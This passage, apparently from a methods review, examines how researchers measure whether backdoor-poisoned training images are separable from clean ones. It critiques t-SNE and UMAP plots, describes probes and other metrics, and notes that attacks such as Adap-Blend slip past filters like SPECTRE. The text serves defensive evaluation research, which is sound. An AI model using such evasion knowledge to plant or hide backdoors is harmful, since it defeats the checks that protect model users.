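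Bergam and colleagues used this property to build an "impostor" dataset from gene-activity measurements of 2,638 cells. Its plot was practically indistinguishable from the original's, although the groups in the impostor data were much less separated. They also proved that a plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with any score between 0 and 1.

The plot still shows neighbours correctly. Adding a constant doesn't change the order of the distances, so in every row of the table each image is closer to all of its own group than to any image of the other. A filter that relies on nearest neighbours could separate the groups perfectly. The plot does not show how large the gap between the groups is compared with the spread of each group. If a defence lowered the silhouette score of the poisoned images from 0.67 to 0.04 in this way, the plots before and after could look identical.

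Real feature vectors rarely match the theorem exactly. An exact impostor for 5,000 images may need 4,999 dimensions, far more than the 512 in a layer of 512 units. But independent noise in every feature has nearly the same effect as adding a constant to the squared distances. If noise in 512 features adds 100 to the squared distances on average, the amount varies by about 6 from pair to pair. That is nearly as much as the difference of 8 between the groups in the example, so the gap would blur somewhat. With more features, the amount varies less. When Bergam and colleagues drew points from two bell-shaped (Gaussian) groups and increased the number of dimensions from 250 to 4,000, the distances became more uniform while the plot hardly changed.

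This can help, because t-SNE may reveal a real group that noise would otherwise hide. Reducing the features with PCA first removes the exact cancellation but doesn't solve the problem. In tests with 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues still obtained similar plots from datasets with very different silhouette scores.

Nearly identical data can also give very different t-SNE plots. Bergam and colleagues changed the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by no more than about 1% and got strikingly different plots. They chose these changes deliberately, so random variation would probably have much less effect. But high-dimensional data are often close to equidistant, so a difference between the plots of a backdoored and a defended model may reflect only a small change in the features.

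The width of a gap also depends on the t-SNE settings. *Efficient Algorithms for t-distributed Stochastic Neighborhood Embedding* (2017) introduced "late exaggeration", which strengthens the attraction between neighbours near the end of the run. With a million handwritten digits, multiplying the attraction by 12 for the last 250 of 1,000 steps made the clusters easier to tell apart. A wider gap in one paper than in another is therefore evidence of a more conspicuous attack only if both used the same settings.

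t-SNE can also misplace points that lie between groups. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) plotted the genetic data of 3,450 people and warned that t-SNE and similar methods may place someone whose parents come from different continents inside one group rather than between the two. Similarly, a triggered image whose features lie halfway between its true class and the target class could appear to belong to just one of them. A half-repaired model might then look fully repaired or not repaired at all.

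### Groups that do not show

A t-SNE plot in which poisoned and clean images mix is weak evidence that an attack leaves no trace in the features. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, presented five datasets whose clear groups don't appear in t-SNE plots. They established the groups from the table of similarities between points, where high values were much denser within groups than between them.

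Yang and colleagues ran t-SNE on datasets of 58,000 to 11 million points for up to 10,000 steps, ten times the default. Three of the plots looked like a single diamond full of small fragments, one was nearly a ball, and the plot of the largest dataset was a tangle. Trying perplexities from 10 to 150 did not reveal the main groups in the three smallest datasets, and neither did changing the heavy tail of the similarity formula.

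Two other optimisation algorithms often reached a lower t-SNE loss, but their plots were no better. A different method, Stochastic Cluster Embedding, showed the groups clearly even though its layouts had a higher t-SNE loss on all three datasets. This suggests that the poor plots result from the loss function itself rather than a failure to minimise it.

None of the five datasets contains neural network features. A network learns to separate its classes, so t-SNE probably shows whole classes more reliably than it showed the groups in these datasets. Poisoned and clean images with the same label are a harder case, because training does not directly reward separating them.

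#### One point that merges two groups

Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated them as expected. They then added one point at the mean of the others, and the two groups merged in the plot. A PCA plot hardly changed. The same thing happened with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

This happens because the centre of a high-dimensional cloud is unusually close to every point in it. If n points are all a squared distance of 1 apart, their average is a squared distance of 1/2 − 1/(2n) from each of them, or about half. A point added at the centre therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of most points and takes weight away from their links to their own group. The effect is stronger at lower perplexities. Bergam and colleagues proved that, at a perplexity of 1, a single added point can make data with a silhouette score of 0.42 indistinguishable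 from data with a score of zero.

The effect also occurs with real data. For 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, each represented by 1,024 numbers from a language model, adding 220 points could halve the plot's silhouette score. Bergam and colleagues call these "poison points", but they are unrelated to backdoors.

An evaluator could accidentally join poisoned and clean images that would otherwise appear separately, for example by adding a label's average feature vector to the data as a landmark. It is safer to leave such landmarks out of the t-SNE run. An attacker might also try to hide a group by planting images with central feature vectors. Bergam and colleagues placed points by hand, but an attacker would have to find images that produce those vectors, which would be harder.

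### Outliers absorbed into the bulk

t-SNE cannot show how far away an extreme outlier is. Bergam and colleagues measure the isolation of a point by the widest empty strip that separates it from all the others, divided by the diameter of the rest (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller). They proved that, with many points, this ratio cannot exceed about 3.3 in any finished t-SNE plot, however extreme the data. (Their discussion gives 3.6, but the theorem and its proof give 3.27.) In their experiments it seldom exceeded 0.2, and t-SNE sometimes placed the outlier in the middle of the other points.

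However far away an outlier is, its probabilities to all other points still sum to one. After t-SNE averages the two directions, the outlier has at least half as much total weight as an average point, and this weight pulls it towards the others. Moving it further away at right angles to the rest of the data may change nothing, because all its squared distances grow by the same amount, which cancels as before. An outlier at a distance of 1,000 can therefore end up in the same place as one at a distance of 10.

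Bergam and colleagues tested this on a dataset of 284,807 financial transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. They plotted a sample of 5,050 that contained 50 frauds, all of them outliers by the strip measure. PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the ordinary transactions, while t-SNE mixed them in.

Poisoned samples are often as rare as these frauds, or rarer. With 150 poisoned images in CIFAR-10's training set, the rate is 0.3% overall and about 3% among the images labelled "bird". Where t-SNE places them probably depends on how similar they are to one another. A fixed patch may give them similar feature vectors, making them neighbours that can form a small group. If the trigger differs from image to image, each poisoned image may be unusual in its own way, so t-SNE would tend to scatter them among the clean images. A filter such as Spectral Signatures, which looks for points far out along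 one direction, might still find them.

A PCA plot of the same features is a quick check, but it can also miss rare groups. A group that makes up 0.3% of the points must lie about 18 standard deviations from the rest to add as much variance as an ordinary direction already has. Conversely, outliers can dominate a PCA plot, as they did when Bergam and colleagues added them to two Gaussian groups. t-SNE still showed the two groups.

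### Errors of set-up

#### Perplexity and rare poison

When a sample of 5,000 images includes only 15 poisoned ones, a perplexity of 30 forces t-SNE to treat clean images as neighbours of the poisoned ones, however distant the clean images are. Suppose each poisoned image is at a distance of 1 from the other poisoned images and 10 from all 4,985 clean ones. t-SNE must then widen that image's Gaussian kernel to a σ of about 2.4, which gives the clean images a combined 8% of the neighbour weight. If the clean images were at a distance of 100, σ would grow to about 24.5 and their share would still be 8%. The plot therefore cannot show which of the two cases is real.

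The clean images' share of the weight rises if some of them are closer than others. If just 50 are nearby, they get about 20% of the weight, and each one pulls much harder. When 8% of the weight goes to clean images, the poisoned group may remain recognisable, but a few strong links are more likely to pull it into a clean region.

At a perplexity of 10, the 14 poisoned neighbours would be enough. If a group appears at 10 and disappears at 30, the higher perplexity probably hid it. Low perplexities can also break ordinary groups into fragments, so the clean reference model needs a plot at the same setting. Very high values destroy all structure. Li and Mossel (2026) proved in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that once the perplexity is at least n − 1, where n is the number of points, the arrangement with the lowest loss puts all the points in one spot.

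#### Which images to include

Plotting 500 poisoned and 500 clean images avoids the perplexity problem but makes separation look easier than it is. If the training set contains 150 poisoned and 5,000 clean images, a filter has to handle ten times as many clean images as the plot shows, and some of them may lie in the apparent gap. The caption should give the proportion of poisoned images in both the plot and the training set.

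Dirty-label attacks need another control. Poisoned truck images labelled "bird" differ from clean bird images in both content and trigger, so they may form a separate cluster because they show trucks. Plotting the same truck images without the trigger would settle this. If these trigger-free images cluster with the poisoned ones, the gap between the poisoned images and the clean birds is not evidence of a backdoor.

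#### Layer and scale

A plot can miss a group because the evaluator chose a layer where it does not appear, as Hou and colleagues' plots showed for several attacks. Joining the activations of several layers into one vector avoids choosing a single layer, but the evaluator must then choose how to scale each one. If the activations in one layer are ten times as large as those in another, the same relative difference adds a hundred times as much to the squared distance. A group that exists only in the layer with small activations could disappear from the joint plot unless the evaluator rescales each layer first.

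The choice of distance also affects what a t-SNE plot shows. If a trigger mainly makes feature vectors longer, Euclidean distance can reveal it, but cosine distance cannot because it compares only the vectors' directions.

#### Seeds and the final cost

When several seeds give different plots, the t-SNE cost is a poor guide to which one is best. In *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, Haridas and Murray (2026) studied perfectly round clouds of data, which contain no groups. They argue that the cost function has infinitely many distinct critical points for such data. The gradient is zero at these arrangements, so the method could stop there, and some of them show false groups. The result depends on two unproven conjectures. It also does not establish how often real runs produce false groups, because a critical point can be unstable.

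Like Yang and colleagues, Haridas and Murray found that a t-SNE plot with a lower loss can be a worse picture of the data. Li and Mossel proved an extreme case for many random points on a high-dimensional sphere. When every point has the same fixed width σ, the arrangement with the lowest loss squeezes nearly all the points into a tiny disc. Useful plots may therefore depend on t-SNE stopping at a good local minimum.

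An evaluator who runs t-SNE with ten seeds should publish all ten plots, not just the one with the lowest loss, and especially not just the one with the clearest gap. Small plots take up little space and let readers check whether the gap appears every time.

#### Colour

De Bodt and colleagues point out that people tend to see clusters even in random patterns. They recommend colouring the same plot by other properties of the data, which can reveal unexpected causes of a pattern. In a backdoor experiment, these properties might include image brightness, file source or the model's confidence. If the poisoned images were compressed an extra time when the attacker saved them, their cluster could partly reflect the compression rather than the trigger.

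### What the guarantees cover

t-SNE became popular because it often does show real groups, and there is theory to support this. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved that it separates groups that are roughly round and far enough apart. This includes mixtures of well-separated log-concave distributions, a family of single-peaked distributions to which the Gaussian belongs. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, analysed early exaggeration, the first phase of a run, and showed that well-separated clusters contract during it. According to Li and Mossel, they gave only an informal argument that the contracted clusters end up apart.

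These results only show how the structure of the data affects the plot, but a reader of a backdoor paper usually has the plot and wants to infer the structure of the data.

Real data often violate the proofs' conditions. Linderman and Steinerberger's proof requires any two points in a cluster of size m to have pᵢⱼ of at least 1/(10nm). Yang and colleagues found that about 46% of the same-cluster pairs in a sample of 10,000 handwritten digits fell below this minimum at a perplexity of 30. None of the nine datasets they checked met all of Arora and colleagues' conditions. Still, t-SNE is known for good plots of handwritten digits, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary for it to work well.

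The guarantee's conditions are especially restrictive when poisoned images are rare. According to Yang and colleagues' summary of Arora and colleagues' result, if n points form k groups, each group must contain at least 0.1 × n/k points. If 5,150 images labelled "bird" form two groups, each group needs at least 258 images, so the guarantee would not apply if only 150 were poisoned.

The proofs also apply to a different procedure from the one people use. Li and Mossel note that the proofs cover the layout at the end of early exaggeration and let the exaggeration factor grow in proportion to the number of points. In practice, the factor is fixed and the run continues long after this phase. In Li and Mossel's experiments, the final layout differed considerably from the one after early exaggeration, which had tighter clusters.

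### UMAP

UMAP has most of the same faults. De Bodt and colleagues explain that it pulls neighbours together more strongly than t-SNE does. This produces tighter and more distinct groups from the same data, so a clear gap in a UMAP plot deserves at least as much caution as one in a t-SNE plot.

Bergam and colleagues repeated several of their experiments with UMAP:

- The cell data and their impostor gave similar-looking groups, although the groups changed position, so the additive constant does not cancel exactly.
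- Tiny changes to 200 nearly equidistant points again produced very different plots.
- One added point at the centre did less damage than it did with t-SNE, but several added points could change the groups considerably.
- UMAP tended to place distant outliers deep inside a group, while t-SNE more often left them at the edge.

UMAP's placement of outliers could make isolated poisoned images even harder to notice. These results come from experiments on a few datasets, not proofs, so they show that the faults occur but not how often. They suggest that a UMAP plot is a poor check on a t-SNE plot, because both can have the same fault.

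PCA is a better second check because it fails in different ways. De Bodt and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets and found that t-SNE preserved the most nearest neighbours. PCA and multidimensional scaling, which is designed to preserve all distances, best reflected the overall distances. But a PCA plot shows only two directions. For a collection of 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs, these captured less than 7% of the variance, and the plot showed little useful structure. Overlap in a PCA plot therefore does not prove that groups overlap in feature space.

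### Good practice

Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, warn that naive use of t-SNE often misrepresents the overall arrangement of the data. They recommend starting from a PCA layout, using a high learning rate (larger steps), and measuring similarity at several scales at once. Multiple scales might also help with rare poison, because a small scale can preserve a group of 15 images while a larger one arranges the rest. They would not reveal the size of a gap, because the additive constant cancels at every perplexity.

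De Bodt and colleagues give 20 recommendations for making and using such plots. Several apply directly to backdoor papers:

- Leave out axis ticks, which suggest that distances in the plot have a meaning, and use the same scale in both directions.
- Report any other settings tried and whether they changed the result.
- If an argument depends heavily on the plot, report how many nearest neighbours it preserves.
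- Do not run clustering or classification on the two-dimensional coordinates.
- Test any pattern independently before drawing a firm conclusion from it.

The warning against analysing t-SNE coordinates also applies to scores calculated from them. If a paper supports its plot with a silhouette score calculated from the t-SNE positions, that score measures only the plot and adds no independent evidence. In the additive-constant example, it would be the same in all four rows of the table, while the silhouette score in the original feature space falls from 0.67 to 0.004.

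## Measuring separability in the original feature space

Latent separability means that the feature vectors of poisoned and clean images with the same label form distinct groups. Evaluators can measure it without reducing the vectors to two dimensions, using distances between groups, a linear classifier, the labels of nearest neighbours or the directions of greatest variance. These measures can lead to different conclusions about the same features, so evaluators should state which one they used.

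All four start from the same data. The evaluator trains a network on the poisoned set, then records the feature vector at a chosen layer for every training image with the target label. In the CIFAR-10 example, that gives vectors for 5,000 clean bird images and 150 poisoned images.

### Silhouette score

For image i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other images in its own group and b(i) its average distance to the images in the other group. Then

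s(i) = [b(i) − a(i)] / max{a(i), b(i)}

and the silhouette score is the average of s(i) over all images. It ranges from −1 to 1. Qi and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1, but their own formula is negative for any image that lies closer, on average, to the other group. If every image had a score of 0.26, b would be 1.35 times a. At 0.47, it would be almost twice a.

When few images are poisoned, the average can hide an obvious poisoned group. Suppose the clean images form a high-dimensional cloud in which any two are 10 units apart, and the poisoned images form a clump at its centre, 1 unit apart from one another. Each poisoned image is then about 7.1 units from every clean one.

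- Poisoned images: s = (7.1 − 1) / 7.1 = 0.86
- Clean images: s = (7.1 − 10) / 10 = −0.29
- Average over 150 poisoned and 5,000 clean images: −0.26

A filter that looks for dense clusters would easily find the poisoned images, but the average score suggests that they overlap completely with the clean images, because 97% of the scores in the average come from clean images. Reporting the average separately for clean and poisoned images avoids this problem.

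The score can also be low when the poisoned images split into several groups. Tajalli and colleagues found that images poisoned with WaNet form subgroups according to their original class, which makes the poisoned group as a whole less compact. They propose a class-specific Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the poisoned images from each original class with the clean images of the target class:

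index = average over original classes of (spread of clean images + spread of poisoned images) / (distance between their centres)

Spread is the average distance to the group's centre, and a higher index means more overlap. The index has no upper limit, so if the two centres nearly coincide for one class, that class can dominate the average. With 150 poisoned images from ten classes, the centre of each poisoned group is computed from only about 15 images.

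Tajalli and colleagues calculate both the index and their silhouette scores from t-SNE coordinates, so their values, which go down to −0.066, measure separability in the t-SNE plots rather than in the original feature space. The same formulas also work on the original feature vectors.

### Eight attacks on CIFAR-10

To test whether backdoors always leave poisoned images separable, Qi and colleagues calculated silhouette scores from the original features, comparing six existing attacks with two of their own, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch. These experiments also tested Spectral Signatures and used 150 poisoned samples per attack. The two new attacks weaken the link between trigger and target label during training and vary the trigger, so that the network relies less on a single strong signal.

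The table also shows how much of the poison two filters removed. Activation Clustering divides the images with each label into clusters and removes any cluster that holds less than 35% of that label's images. SPECTRE uses robust statistics, which a few outliers barely distort, to find the images that deviate most from the rest.

| Attack | Silhouette score | t-SNE plot | Removed by Activation Clustering (%) | Removed by SPECTRE (%) |
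|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.47 | Separate | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Dynamic | 0.44 | Separate | 30.6 | 99.8 |
| Clean-label | 0.40 | Separate | 33.3 | 100.0 |
| ISSBA | 0.39 | Separate | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| TaCT | 0.29 | Separate | 33.1 | 100.0 |
| Blended | 0.26 | Separate | 0.0 | 96.4 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.11 | Mixed | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.09 | Mixed | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two new attacks worked despite their low scores. Their ASR was 76.5% and 97.5% without a defence, and 69.0% and 94.8% after SPECTRE and retraining. They are counterexamples to the assumption that a working backdoor must leave a separate group for a filter to find.

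Among the six older attacks, the silhouette score poorly predicts whether a particular filter will work. ISSBA's score of 0.39 is well above TaCT's 0.29, but Activation Clustering removed none of ISSBA's poison and about a third of TaCT's. SPECTRE removed all the poison from both attacks. The SCAn filter removed all of TaCT's poison but only 62.9% of Dynamic's, although Dynamic had the second-highest score.

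Activation Clustering probably failed on ISSBA because of where it divided the images. It removed no images, clean or poisoned, which means no cluster fell below the 35% limit. If the clustering step splits the birds into two large groups, for example by background, the 150 poisoned images stay inside one of them.

Qi and colleagues gave both SPECTRE and Spectral Signatures the true number of poisoned samples, which a deployer would not know. SPECTRE removes images from only one class, so it removes no poison if it chooses the wrong class. This may explain why it removed none of the poison from the Dynamic, TaCT or Blended attacks on GTSRB, a dataset of German road signs. Spectral Signatures, usually the weaker filter on CIFAR-10, removed between 70.9% and 97.5% of the poison from the same three attacks on GTSRB.

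Separability also depends on the network and the number of poisoned samples. The results in the table come from ResNet-20, which has 64 features in its last hidden layer. On that network, Spectral Signatures removed 13.3% of Adap-Blend's poisoned samples and 10.0% of Adap-Patch's. On VGG-16, which has 512 features in that layer, it removed 59.3% and 53.3%. Qi and colleagues also found that their attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned samples. An attack can therefore be described as inseparable only for a particular network, poisoning rate and test.

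### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier trained to tell poisoned feature vectors from clean ones. It calculates w·r + b for each feature vector r and predicts "poisoned" if the result is positive. The evaluator supplies the true labels, and training finds the weights w and the offset b. Common choices are logistic regression and the support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary with the widest margin between the groups.

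Qi and colleagues fitted an SVM to the features and plotted each image's distance from the boundary. Poisoned and clean images were much closer together for the two new attacks than for the older ones, but a difference remained. The SVM, which used the labels, therefore found a difference that was not visible in the mixed t-SNE plots.

#### Why a probe can separate anything

A probe can separate two groups perfectly even if they do not differ at all. With 512 features, it has 513 adjustable numbers, 512 weights and one offset. To separate n images, it is enough to solve n equations:

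w·r(i) + b = 1 if image i is labelled poisoned, and −1 if it is labelled clean

If n is at most 513 and the points are in general position, these equations have a solution for every possible labelling. General position means that no feature vector is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to one, which is normally true of noisy data. A probe trained on 150 poisoned and 300 clean images can therefore separate all 450 perfectly, even if the labels were assigned at random. Even with 1,026 points, half of all possible labellings are separable. The limit of 513 is lower if some features are always zero or duplicate one another.

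Adding images makes a perfect score less likely, but a linear probe can still score too high when tested on the images used to fit it. Suppose the features are Gaussian, and the evaluator picks 150 of 5,150 images at random and labels them poisoned. A linear discriminant, another kind of linear probe, fitted to and tested on these images would have an AUC of about 0.68 with 64 features and 0.92 with 512. On new images labelled the same way, its expected AUC would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

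Some of the difference that remained in the SVM plots could be due to overfitting, since Qi and colleagues do not mention any held-out images. With 64 features and over 5,000 images, overfitting alone could not separate two groups perfectly, but it could make overlapping groups look somewhat different.

#### Held-out images and shuffled labels

The remedy is to test the probe on images that it was not trained on.

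1. Divide the poisoned and clean images into five parts with the same share of poison in each.
2. Train the probe on four parts and score the fifth, then repeat until every part has been the test set.
3. Calculate the AUC or the true positive rate at a low false positive rate.
4. Shuffle the labels, keeping 150 images marked as poisoned, and repeat the whole procedure many times.

Triggered and untriggered copies of the same picture must be in the same part. Only the training parts should be used to rescale features or choose settings.

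Shuffling the labels breaks any link between them and the images, so the average AUC of the shuffled runs should be close to 0.5. With 150 poisoned and 5,000 clean images, most results should lie between 0.45 and 0.55. A much higher average means that information about the test images is leaking into the training. The probability that the real labels give a higher AUC than all of 99 shuffles by chance is 1%.

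Shuffling does not show why the groups differ, so a probe needs the same two controls as a t-SNE plot: the clean reference model and the poisoned pictures without their triggers.

Training a separate probe on each layer would measure the differences between layers that Hou and colleagues saw in t-SNE plots. If the evaluator reports only the best layer, they must also select the best layer in each run with shuffled labels, or the comparison will favour the real labels.

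### Separable with labels, hidden without them

A high probe score shows that a boundary between poisoned and clean images exists. A data filter has to find that boundary without knowing which images are poisoned, which is much harder. An attack can therefore be separable in a probe test and still defeat every filter. *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, a 2026 paper on backdoors in models that reason without writing out their steps, reports attacks on which a probe reached an AUC of 1.0, yet the tested defences lowered the attacks' ASR by no more than half a point.

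The direction along which a test measures the difference can matter as much as the labels. Suppose two features have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and a trigger raises both by 1. The line through the two group means weights both features equally, so noise in the first hides the shift in the second. The AUC along that line is only about 0.56, and the silhouette score is about 0.01. Whitening rescales the data so that every direction has the same ordinary variation. The shift in the second feature is then 10 standard deviations, and the groups separate almost perfectly.

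*INSEP* (2026) measured an even larger contrast in a language model trained to make two classes of prompt hard to tell apart. The study concerns refusals, not backdoors. On held-out prompts, the AUC was 0.488 along the line between the class means and 0.999 along a whitened direction. Someone who used only the first test would have concluded that the training had erased the difference between the classes.

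SPECTRE also whitens the features, using a robust estimate of how the clean features vary. This is a likely reason it found ISSBA's poisoned images when Activation Clustering did not.

An evaluation should therefore report both the held-out score of a probe trained on labels marking which samples are poisoned and the share of poison that a filter removes without those labels. It should also state any other information the filter was given, such as the number of poisoned samples. If the probe scores high but the filter removes little poison, a better filter might still succeed. If both results are low, that layer may contain little that any linear filter could use, although a curved boundary could still separate the poisoned samples from the clean ones.

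### Nearest-neighbour agreement

This check measures how many of a poisoned image's nearest neighbours are also poisoned. For each of the poisoned images, the evaluator finds the k images with the closest feature vectors:

agreement = average over poisoned images of (poisoned images among the k nearest) / k

With 150 poisoned images among 5,150, the agreement expected by chance is 149 / 5,149, or 2.9%. The number k should be well below the number of poisoned images, and 10 would be reasonable here. If the poison splits into small groups, k should be smaller than the number of images in each group.

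Neighbour agreement works in several cases where the silhouette score fails. The tight clump at the centre of the clean cloud would have an agreement of 100%, despite its average silhouette of −0.26. Ten small clumps in different places would also have an agreement of 100%. In the earlier t-SNE example, adding a constant reduced the silhouette score to almost zero but does not change the agreement.

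Nearest-neighbour agreement is a weaker measure when two broad groups overlap. Suppose a single feature follows a bell curve in both groups, and the poisoned images are shifted by two standard deviations. A probe would have an AUC of 0.92. But clean images are 33 times as common, so they supply most of the neighbours even around the centre of the poisoned group. Agreement for poisoned images would be only about 28%, which looks low but is ten times the chance level. Irrelevant features would reduce it further because they add noise to every distance.

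A filter can also use neighbours, but the poison labels are hidden from it, so it has to compare something else. *TraceGuard* (2026), which filters training data for models that combine images and text, includes a score for how much a sample disagrees with its neighbours. Its true positive rate was 90% on one attack and 75% on another. On a third attack, BadCLIP, the best of all the paper's scores caught only 28% of the poison. The paper therefore combines several measures instead of relying on a single threshold.

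### Projection on principal directions

Let r̄ be the mean of the feature vectors with one label and v₁ the direction in which they vary most, which PCA identifies. The projection of image i is

z(i) = (r(i) − r̄)·v₁

Spectral Signatures removes the images with the largest z². An evaluator who knows which images are poisoned can instead calculate the AUC of z², which measures how well z² ranks poisoned images above clean ones across all thresholds. Repeating the calculation for each of the next nine directions shows whether the signal lies in one of them rather than in the first.

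As in a PCA plot, rare poison may add too little variance to influence the leading directions. Shifting a share p of the images by a distance d adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance in the direction of the shift. With 150 poisoned images among 5,150, the shift must be about six standard deviations to double that variance. A probe would easily detect a shift of four standard deviations, but the shift might not appear in any of the leading directions.

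*DSBA* (2026) nevertheless presents a PCA plot with mixed groups as a demonstration of "optimal stealth in the latent space".

### Newer measures and the images behind them

Some recent measures compare whole distributions or single features. Tajalli and colleagues use the discriminant sliced-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far triggered features have shifted along the directions that best separate them from clean ones. On CIFAR-10 at a 0.3% poisoning rate, it suggested a different conclusion from their silhouette scores.

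| Attack | ASR (%) | Silhouette score (from t-SNE) | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 94.8 | 0.276 | 2.08 |
| Adap-Blend | 87.9 | 0.149 | 2.10 |
| Narcissus | 98.9 | −0.007 | 1.90 |

Adap-Blend is about half as separable as Blended by silhouette score, but the two are equally separable by Wasserstein distance. The metrics use different formulas, but Tajalli and colleagues also applied them to different images, calculating the silhouette scores from poisoned training images and the distances from triggered test images. Adap-Blend and Narcissus use a weaker trigger in training than at test time, so their training images may be hard to filter while their test inputs still stand out. Researchers who report separability should state whether they measured it on training or test images.

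A small distance can also mean that the attack failed. At the same poisoning rate on Tiny-ImageNet, BppAttack, which reduces the number of colours in an image, had a distance of only 0.049 and an ASR of 4.7%. *TraceGuard* weakened five attacks without changing the share of poisoned data, and found that the features moved less from their clean values as the attacks became weaker. The separability of two attacks is therefore comparable only when their undefended ASRs are similar.

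*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) looks for a single feature that responds to the trigger. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a longer list in which few values are active at a time. Its Backdoor Isolation Score for each feature is

score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

where the feature counts as active on an input if its value is above its own 95th percentile. The percentile limits the score when triggers are common. If half of the inputs are triggered, a feature can be active on at most a tenth of them, so even an ideal one would score only 0.18. The paper reports the feature with the highest score. To avoid rewarding a lucky choice among thousands of features, an evaluator should choose the feature on one half of the data and score it on the other.

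### Separation after a defence

The same measures can show whether a repaired model still represents the trigger. The best data for this are test images from outside the target class, with each image included both with and without the trigger. Both groups then contain the same images apart from the trigger, so a probe cannot separate them by their other content.

A repaired model may classify every triggered image correctly and still keep the two groups apart. Suppose the trigger moves the feature vector from r to r + δ. The last layer is linear, so the score of the target class t changes relative to that of the true class y by

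(w_t − w_y)·δ

where w_t and w_y are the last layer's weights for the two classes. If this is zero for every pair of classes, the prediction stays the same however large δ is. A probe would have an AUC of 1.0, ASR would be at a clean model's level, and RA would equal the accuracy on the same images without the trigger.

Some defences can meet their goal without removing the shift in feature vectors. Iwahana and colleagues, for example, fine-tune the network to label shifted feature vectors correctly. High separation after such a defence does not mean that the defence has failed, so RA is needed to tell whether it worked.

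| Separation compared with the clean reference model | RA compared with the clean reference model | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Similar | The model still represents the trigger but classifies correctly |
| Higher | Lower | The trigger still affects predictions, so check ASR for the remaining backdoor |
| Similar | Similar | No sign of the backdoor at this layer |
| Similar | Lower | The repair has probably damaged the network, so check CA |

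If a probe has an AUC of 0.80 on the clean reference model and 0.82 on the defended one, almost all of the separation is normal.

(w_t − w_y)·δ measures how much the remaining shift raises the target class's score relative to the true class's, which shows whether it could change the prediction. If the true class normally leads by 8 points, a trigger that adds 12 changes the prediction, but one that adds only 0.5 after the repair rarely will. High separation is still a reason to run a relearning test, even when this increase is small.

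Altered triggers may also exploit what remains of the backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes altered triggers that move features in the same direction as the original trigger, so the evaluator should also measure ASR and RA for them.

The direction that separates the groups best may not be the one that affects the output most. In the undefended model that *INSEP* tested, the whitened direction separated the two classes of prompt perfectly, but removing it changed the model's behaviour less than removing the line between the class means did. Probe scores measure what information the features contain, but measuring how much the model uses that information requires an experiment that changes the features.
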